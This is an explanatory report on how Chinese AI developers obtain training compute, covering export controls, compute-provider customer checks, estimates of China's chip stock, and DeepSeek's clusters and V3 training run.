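# Where Chinese AI developers get their training compute: owned clusters, domestic clouds, state networks and chips rented abroad

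## What is the claim that frontier training depends on rented cloud capacity?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful of these chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. Chinese developers have continued to train large models. Some use chips they own, some use Chinese clouds or Chinese-made chips, and some rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

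The claim is that developers train frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability available when they come out) on rented cloud capacity. It matters for policy because, if developers rent their computing power, a government can require the companies that rent it out to establish who their customers are, much as banks must. Whether the claim is true of Chinese developers is a separate question from whether it is true of American ones.

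### Training a model on a cluster

A language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a program has the model predict the next token (a short word or part of one) throughout enormous amounts of text, and adjusts the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Post-training then tunes the model further on selected examples and uses reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards successful attempts at tasks. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

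The chips that do this arithmetic are called accelerators, and a cluster is a large number of them joined by a fast network. They normally sit close together because they have to exchange results constantly during a run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) goes further and says that large training runs require chips in one physical place, at least with the methods of the time. A developer therefore can't easily assemble a frontier run from groups of a few hundred chips at different sites, and has to use someone else's very large cluster or build one.

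How large? There is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

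The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts. Much of such a network consists of separate blocks (the experts), and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters in the other blocks do no arithmetic for that token, so they add nothing to the count. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* describes Inkling, an American model that has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for any one token. The rule gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for training a model of that shape on 15 trillion tokens (a round number for illustration, not Inkling's own). Using all 975 billion parameters in the calculation would give an answer about 24 times too high. The idle experts still take up memory, so they raise the number of chips a developer needs but not the amount of arithmetic.

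An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for comparisons, can in theory do about 10^15 operations per second. In practice, perhaps 40% of that capacity goes into the model's own calculations, a share known as model FLOPs utilisation. At that rate, the run above would take one H100 nearly 300 years, or 10,000 of them about eleven days.

But the formula covers only the final pre-training run. It leaves out post-training, failed runs and earlier experiments, which together can use more computing power than the final run. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites the group's earlier estimate that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into research and experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can therefore need far more chips in total than the formula gives for the model it eventually releases.

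### Owning, leasing and renting

A developer owns a cluster when the chips belong to it or its corporate group, even if it pays for space, power and cooling in someone else's data center, as many companies do.

Renting means using another company's chips over a network, under a contract that may last an hour or several years. Long contracts are common at frontier scale, although "cloud" tends to suggest hourly rental. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes Chinese customers reserving capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years at a time. People often call these deals leases, but they also use "lease" when a finance company buys the servers and the developer runs them in its own data center. The difference matters for checking customers because in the second case no outside operator is watching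 the machines or able to switch them off, even though the developer doesn't own them.

Dependence on Western chips, on rented computing and on Western cloud companies are easy to confuse. A firm that buys Nvidia chips and runs them in Beijing depends on Western chips but not on a cloud. A start-up that rents Huawei chips from a Chinese cloud depends on renting, but on nothing Western. A firm that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from a Malaysian company depends on both Western chips and renting, but not on a Western cloud company.

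### The case for checking customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) worked out a detailed scheme for customer checks for AI, an idea Microsoft had already suggested. They started from a gap in the export controls. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one, and American cloud providers did not have to verify the company's identity.

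They looked to the cloud because of the premise at issue here. AI demands so much computing power, they wrote, that most developers find it impractical to build and maintain their own data centres, and instead rent from cloud providers, most of which are in the United States.

A provider bills by the hour for each chip, so it can also work out a customer's total FLOP without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested starting the checks at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which in 2023 would have covered only a handful of models. A provider would have to verify the identity and ultimate owners of any customer on course to exceed that threshold, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. A separate change to the export rules would require a licence to sell that much compute to companies on the Entity List,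 the American register of foreign organisations under special trade restrictions. Egan and Heim expected that orders of this size would rarely surprise providers, since they usually go through a sales team rather than a web form.

They also thought rented compute was easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country. (*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a public comment by Heim and Egan, made the same argument.) This was partly why they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds. A ban would also cost American companies business and push China towards its own chips or other suppliers.

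Heim and colleagues widened the argument in March 2024. They proposed four jobs for compute providers: securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying who customers are and broadly what they are doing, and in some cases enforcing rules by withdrawing access. They thought providers could probably use data they already had to tell large training runs from inference and to measure those runs, but would need access to customers' files to check details such as which data went into a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had already begun the process of requiring providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

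*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a case that shows the gap was real. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, and this became known only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents. The case is decent evidence that providers weren't checking for such use, but it is no evidence about frontier training, which takes far more computing power than a university's cloud account provides.

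Egan and Heim acknowledged that AI developers might evade the proposed scheme by splitting up training runs, much as bank customers split up deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, or by hiding behind shell companies. They also conceded that a US-only scheme could, over time, send customers to countries with looser rules.

A more difficult problem is that some developers don't use a cloud provider at all. Egan and Heim said it could be desirable for large technology companies to keep similar records of their own internal use, and that this would probably require new presidential authority. Heim and colleagues argued more firmly that a company should not escape the rules by calling its usage internal. That is reasonable for companies the regulator can reach, but their list of the most notable hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centres) includes Alibaba, ByteDance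 and Tencent alongside Microsoft and Google. The three Chinese companies all develop AI models, and an American rule for American cloud providers does not cover a Chinese company that uses its own chips in China.

### Three claims inside the premise

The claim that frontier training depends on rented cloud capacity combines three claims: that frontier developers rent their compute rather than own it, that they rent from a small number of providers, and that those providers are subject to Western law. Customer checks work as intended only if all three are true, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

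Even in the United States, only some leading AI developers depend on rented computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. But Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, and SpaceXAI's parent company has so much capacity that it rents some to Anthropic and Google.

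Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That makes the industry very concentrated, but the figure includes chips that owners don't rent out, and Meta has mostly kept its chips for itself. The underlying data also misses some owners and covers only five chip makers, of which Huawei is the only Chinese one. Chinese developers face a different set of suppliers from American ones, so a worldwide share is weak evidence of which companies they pay.

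The hardest condition to establish is that providers answer to Western law. As Tan explained in May 2026, Chinese companies could then legally rent restricted chips, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department had more power over foreign data centres than over domestic ones. It could attach conditions to the export of chips to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, though it had not done so. But a sale to a company operating within the United States isn't an export, so the export rules gave the department little power over it. A US rule of November 2026 has since addressed remote access. Tan also suspects that Chinese firms prefer data centres in third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, customers already choose providers partly by which law applies to them, and a new duty would give them another reason to do so.

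### What Chinese companies could buy

A company that can easily buy good chips has less need to rent them, so the history of the export controls is directly relevant to the claim that frontier training depends on rented cloud capacity.

- October 2022: The US Commerce Department requires licences for exports to China of chips above set limits on computing power and on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 are both over the line. Nvidia brings out the A800 and H800, with slower links, for Chinese buyers.
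- October 2023: The department drops the test of link speed and relies on total processing performance (roughly, trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers) and on how densely a chip packs that performance. The A800 and H800 now need licences too, and Nvidia designs the much weaker H20.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which includes limited steps on cloud access. The Trump administration suspends it before it takes effect.
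- April 2025: The government tells Nvidia that the H20 also needs a licence, which stops sales until Washington relents that summer.
- December 2025: President Trump says he will allow sales to approved Chinese customers of the H200, a chip of the H100's generation (called Hopper) with more memory.

Chips were slow to arrive after the H200 decision. Shipments had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing, which was pressing its technology companies to use Chinese chips, also showed little enthusiasm. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). ByteDance and Tencent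 received their first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American licence at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia's sales to China then stopped again. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in its third quarter, but on November 17, 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that its forecasts no longer included any such sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips.

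Four years of controls have not left Chinese models far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes models that anyone can download and counts the days back to when a publicly available closed model first matched their score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

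The 93 days include the month since Moonshot released the model's weights, when the gap was 64 days. Even 64 days may slightly overstate the gap, because Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counting from that day gives about 52 days. But American laboratories may have had equally good models in private for some time, as Raschka says. The gap is probably best thought of as a few months.

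### How good is the evidence?

A test score doesn't show what hardware a model was trained on, or how much of it. That information has to come from other sources, some of which are much more reliable than others.

The best source is a developer's technical report, the paper released with a model. The developer knows which chips it used and for how long. But it also decides what to leave out, and a company that trained on chips it was not supposed to have would have a reason not to mention them. So a report is strong evidence for what it states, but rather weak evidence that the developer used no other chips.

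Securities filings are the next source of evidence. Their figures are fairly reliable because a company that lies in a prospectus or an annual report risks legal penalties. But most of the figures are sums of money, and a company can report what it spent on computing services without saying which chips it rented or in which country.

Estimates based on satellite images rank third. Analysts can see buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infer from them how many chips a site could hold, but the images don't identify the chips or the customer. Estimates of computing power are imprecise even for companies that disclose a lot. Epoch AI used power disclosures, financial filings, outside estimates and its own analysis of data centres to estimate that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Chinese companies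 are unlikely to be easier to measure.

Reporting from unnamed sources ranks below that. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, for instance, relies on three people with knowledge of the matter for its account of Kessler pressing staff to approve sales faster. Readers can't judge what those people saw or wanted, though the reporters know who they are and three sources are better than one.

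Journalism based on documents ranks close to the filings as evidence, because other people can check the records. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around restricted Nvidia chips (ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026)). The total includes plans as well as finished installations, and buildings as well as chips, so it is better evidence of demand than of working clusters.

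Leaks are the weakest evidence. When a screenshot or internal memo is of unknown origin, nobody vouches for its contents and readers can't tell what the rest of the file said. Some leaks turn out to be accurate, but until a filing or a second, independent source supports it, a leak is mainly a hint about where to look.

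## How much AI computing power do Chinese companies have?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies probably owned the equivalent of about two million Nvidia H100s, or around a tenth of the world's AI computing power, though anything from 1.2 to 3 million H100s is plausible. The often-quoted share of 5% is lower mainly because it leaves out smuggled chips and those made by smaller Chinese chipmakers.

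### Counting the chips

Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the computing power in all the leading AI chips sold in recent years, while Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese share had fallen over time.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses chipmakers' revenue to work out how many chips they delivered, then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. China is one of the easier cases because Chinese companies bought the vast majority of Huawei's Ascend chips and of export-compliant chips such as Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308X.

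To add different chips together, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. It handles uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for them many times and calculates the median result and the spread.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the computing power Chinese companies can use, whether or not they own it. The analyst Aqib Zakaria put the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

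| Source of the chips | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | In Epoch AI's 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes |
| Foreign chips, smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | No |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei's only |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | No |

The two estimates are much closer than they seem. Zakaria took most of his numbers for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI. Those two categories total about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, just under 6% of the 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Smaller Chinese chipmakers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin, add about 200,000. Smuggled chips bring the total owned by Chinese companies to 1.8 million, or about 9%.

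Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China's models would need for training and daily use, and also got about 2.8 million. The two compared results only afterwards. The ranges are so wide that some of the agreement must be luck, and ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

H100-equivalents are also a crude unit, and a better guide to training capacity than to how many users a company can serve. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory so quickly that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models.

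Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later gave a higher share, reporting that about 10% of AI computing power has ended up in China since 2022 and 72% in the United States. The figures come from an October 2026 database built on customs records and domestic production. They count chips by country, so chips that a Chinese company keeps in Malaysia don't add to China's share. Smuggled chips may well add to it, because the law against the trade is American and Chinese customs officers have little reason to hide it.

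### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates more smuggling than ChinaTalk does, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million).

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China. It added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got about 700,000.

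The first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered, which is close to a guess. Epoch AI used a middle value of 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%.

Nearly 40% of the alleged total also comes from one company, Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and couldn't find about 50,000 of its chips. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate already allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

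Trade statistics are independent evidence that the smuggling is large. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Juniewicz finds the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, go further and put the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is over a million H100s. Part of their evidence is that trade data for Malaysia and Indonesia imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far more than an ordinary server costs. Their total relies partly on private data that outsiders can't check, but a million H100s would be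 within Epoch AI's range.

### What 2026 has added

Grunewald had forecast that China would add about 320,000 B300-equivalents to its existing computing power in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip that does roughly as much 8-bit arithmetic as two and a half H100s, so his central forecast is about 800,000 H100-equivalents.

Legal imports have been far lower than he allowed for. In November, Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since President Trump approved their sale. An H200 is no faster than an H100 at arithmetic.

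Huawei has probably added much more. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and estimates that the 2026 chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress, cited by Feith in a text for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, gives a lower estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or at most about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Even the higher figure is less than 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship this year. Chinese companies are gaining computing power quickly, but their share of the world total is probably still falling.

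American enforcement could also cut off much of the computing power Chinese companies use. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up almost half of China's computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects that strict enforcement against both, together with an end to H200 sales, would leave the United States with 12 times the computing power available to Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 6 times.

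### The 15% share and the official totals

An older figure gives China about 15% of the world's AI computing power, and writers such as Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, have repeated it. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), for which Pilz and colleagues listed about 500 AI clusters from public information and added up their performance.

Their 15% is China's share, by location, of the clusters they could find in March 2025, a list they thought covered only 10–20% of the world's total. It includes a university's machine in Beijing but not a Chinese company's cluster in Singapore. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems. But American companies don't announce every cluster either, so the estimate of China's share could be too high or too low. The difference between the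 15% of 2025 and the 5% of 2026 doesn't show that China's position collapsed.

The Chinese government publishes its own totals in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, but the operations can use numbers of different lengths, and chips work faster on shorter ones. An H100 can do about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations.

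Tao gives an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured in 16-bit operations. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives an official target of 300 exaflops for the same year, measured in 32-bit operations. Although the target is the smaller number, taken literally it would require about 4.5 million H100s, compared with 800,000 for the total.

A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, double the June figure. If both totals were in 16-bit operations, China would have had to install the equivalent of another 800,000 H100s in six months. But Huawei made only about 800,000 chips in the whole year, all weaker than the H100, and Nvidia's official sales had largely stopped. The two totals more likely count different things. The research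 firm IDC had projected 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025, according to Tao.

Even a consistent national total would be a poor guide to training compute, because it would not show who owns the chips or how many are in each cluster.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Analysts can measure a single site more directly. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It is one of China's largest data centres, but has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

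Epoch AI bases its estimate on the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the size and number of the cooling towers indicate roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI uses a model to convert cooling capacity into power capacity, and reduces the figure because reports suggest that only about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied. It then calculates how many chips that power would support. It infers the type of chip, here the Ascend 910B and 910C, from company disclosures and from what Huawei had available at the time.

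The images also help show when a building starts operating. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a coloured smear. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers, but no vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not count it. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. On this evidence, the campus grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August.

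The estimate of power is probably better than the estimate of computing power, which would be wrong if the racks held different chips.

A site this size is still big enough for a large training run. The first building alone, with 19,000 H100-equivalents, could in principle complete the 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP run from the earlier example in about six days, though Huawei's chips would probably achieve lower utilisation than the 40% assumed there. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American companies, which limits how many experiments they can run and how many users they can serve, but one of them can still assemble enough chips for a large run.

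### Why market share says little about training

*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers now have more than half of their home market for AI chips. The title suggests that their chips are still not the usual choice for the largest training runs.

Chinese chipmakers' share of AI chip sales in China rose partly because Nvidia could sell so little, and it would have risen even if they had sold no more chips than before. This year's sales figures also exclude the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought in earlier years, which still work. They exclude chips that developers rent abroad too, and probably smuggled chips.

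Chip counts can also be misleading. ChinaTalk estimated that T-Head had sold about 470,000 chips, but their combined computing power equals that of only 70,500 H100s, which is less than the campus at Horinger has.

Half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 are the 950PR, which Huawei designed for inference rather than training, specifically for the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. It probably uses slower memory because Huawei can't get enough of the fast kind. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, at least for the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Some do train on Chinese chips, at extra cost.

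Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each needs perhaps tens of thousands of good chips for a run, out of the millions in the country. Chinese chipmakers could therefore supply most of the market even if all of these companies trained on Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI's ownership data can't be used to check whether they do, because it groups all Chinese buyers together and doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek, Alibaba or ByteDance has.

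## What did DeepSeek train on?

DeepSeek trained V3, the model that first brought it wide attention, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in its own cluster. It has disclosed much less about V4, which it released in April 2026. It trained V4 partly on Huawei chips, but nobody outside the company has shown which chips it used for pre-training, and an American official alleges that it used Nvidia chips it could not legally buy. The evidence that DeepSeek owns most of its computing power is much stronger than the evidence about exactly what hardware it owns.

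### A hedge fund's clusters

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also runs DeepSeek. The fund used machine learning for trading and was buying chips years before it had a language model. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, quotes a 2023 interview in which Liang said the fund went from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. It kept its first few hundred cards in a commercial data centre and started building its own machine rooms when it outgrew that. Liang said the motive was mainly curiosity.

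High-Flyer began its second large cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, in 2021 on a budget of 1 billion yuan (about $155 million at the time). In 2022 the cluster had 5,000 Nvidia A100s in 625 servers. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers. The arrival date of the other 5,000 matters because exporting A100s to China has required an American licence since October 2022. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates High-Flyer's investment in 10,000 A100s to 2021, before any restrictions. These figures are consistent if High-Flyer ordered the chips together and installed them in stages.

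The engineers kept the cluster's cost down by buying the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server's PCIe slots, rather than Nvidia's ready-made DGX machines, in which fast direct links called NVLink join all eight chips. Most popular models at the time had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory, so slower links were tolerable. Each server also had only one network card for computing traffic and storage, while a DGX has nine. An and colleagues report that each chip did about 83% as much arithmetic as its DGX counterpart, and that the whole cluster cost about half as much as a DGX cluster of the same size. The PCIe cluster drew a little over 3 megawatts.

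The slower links made training harder to program. Each chip calculates parameter changes from its own share of the text, and the chips must add their results together before the next step. Nvidia's standard software passes the results around a ring of chips, which uses much of the limited PCIe capacity. The High-Flyer and DeepSeek engineers wrote HFReduce, a program that copies the results from a server's eight chips into main memory, where the server's CPU adds them up. Only the sum travels to other servers. In their tests, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's software. They later added NVLink bridges between pairs of chips for training language models.

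An and colleagues also wrote that they preferred to own their hardware because, although cloud services are convenient, the bills over a project of about two years could equal the price of a dedicated cluster. Egan and Heim had assumed that most AI developers would find it impractical to build their own. High-Flyer was unusual in having both the money and several years of experience. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023 and funded it with its own money, at a time when outside investors had little interest.

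DeepSeek trained its early language models on Fire-Flyer 2. The cluster also had enough computing power to train V3 in about six weeks, assuming 10,000 A100s running at 40% of their measured speed, but its network would probably have been a serious bottleneck. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model whose experts sit on different chips, so data about each token has to travel to the chosen experts and back, and Fire-Flyer 2 had only one network card for every eight chips. The next design An and colleagues described, intended for mixture-of-experts models, had one card per chip.

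### The V3 training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is DeepSeek's best disclosure of its hardware. It refers to "our cluster with 2048 H800 GPUs" and gives the GPU hours for each training stage. Nvidia could sell the H800 to Chinese buyers without a licence until October 2023.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
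| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

If all 2,048 chips worked throughout, the run took

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

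DeepSeek's figures, which some people have doubted, can be checked against each other. The pre-training hours come to 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so to train a model of this size on this much text, each H800 must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is around 35% of the chip's theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, or 17% of its speed on 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so the true utilisation lies between the two, which is ordinary. The training therefore didn't need a hidden cluster. The check would fail only if DeepSeek had misreported the model's size or the amount of text. Anyone can confirm the size by downloading the model, but outsiders can't verify the amount of text.

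*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower performance. Meta used 11 times as many hours, almost entirely because Llama does more arithmetic per token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek did not get far more work out of each chip, but keeping its H800s as busy as Meta's H100s was still an achievement because the H800's links are slower. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that chips could send data for one batch of text while computing on another.

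DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million total by multiplying its GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used its own cluster, so the total is not what it paid for the chips, nor is it evidence that it rented any. The company said the total excludes earlier research and smaller experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. Patel and colleagues note that a team took several months to develop multi-head latent attention, one of V3's main innovations, which reduces the data the model stores about earlier text. V3 also learned part of its reasoning ability from an early model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU hours of post-training don't include that model's own training.

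DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, on V3. The original R1 paper gave no figure for computing power, which Patel and colleagues took as a sign that DeepSeek had more chips than it disclosed. When the journal Nature published the paper in September 2025, DeepSeek gave a figure of about 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same notional price. That is about 5% of V3's total, so R1's official training run was no reason to suspect a much larger cluster, though the experiments before it may have needed one.

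### How many chips did it have?

Patel and colleagues believed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with High-Flyer. They also mentioned large orders for the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time, so the other 30,000 were presumably H20s. They put the total cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion.

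A stock of 50,000 Hopper chips is consistent with a training run on 2,048, because the two companies also used their chips for trading, research and serving users. DeepSeek was serving V3 and R1 on its own H800s, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The mixed stock also had far less computing power than 50,000 H100s. If 30,000 of the chips were H20s, each equivalent to about 0.15 of an H100, the total was about 25,000 H100-equivalents.

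The basis for the estimate is hard to judge. SemiAnalysis tracks the chip supply chain closely, and Patel and colleagues were specific about the mix of chips. But they presented the total as a belief and kept the supporting detail for a model they sell. The 10,000 H100s most need documentation, because the export controls of October 2022 already covered that chip. Patel and colleagues attribute the cluster's size to the slowness of the controls, which explains the H800s well but the H100s rather poorly.

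They also wrote that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, which agrees with the company's papers. This matters more to the question of renting than whether the number of chips was 50,000 or 25,000.

### The leaked transcript

A later, lower number comes from a leaked 42-page transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors, which spread through the Chinese internet in July 2026. According to a note in the file, software transcribed a nearly four-hour recording from May 20, AI then tidied up the text, and some names and numbers may be wrong. Yao (姚) searched for the recording but did not find it.

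Some evidence still supports the transcript. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, report that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed both the meeting and the content. DeepSeek had not answered their questions by publication. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, recounts a later Bloomberg report that Liang was frustrated at the exposure of confidential talks and that DeepSeek had paused its next round of fundraising. The transcript is probably authentic, but any single figure in it could be a transcription error.

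In the transcript, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek has always built all its own clusters and will certainly build large ones in future. This is the most direct statement on whether DeepSeek rents. The investors had money at stake and might have held a false answer against him, but he also had an interest in making the company look self-reliant. An American official had told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was seeking access to American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, but did not say whether it had succeeded. Any such access would have been in addition to clusters whose existence is well documented.

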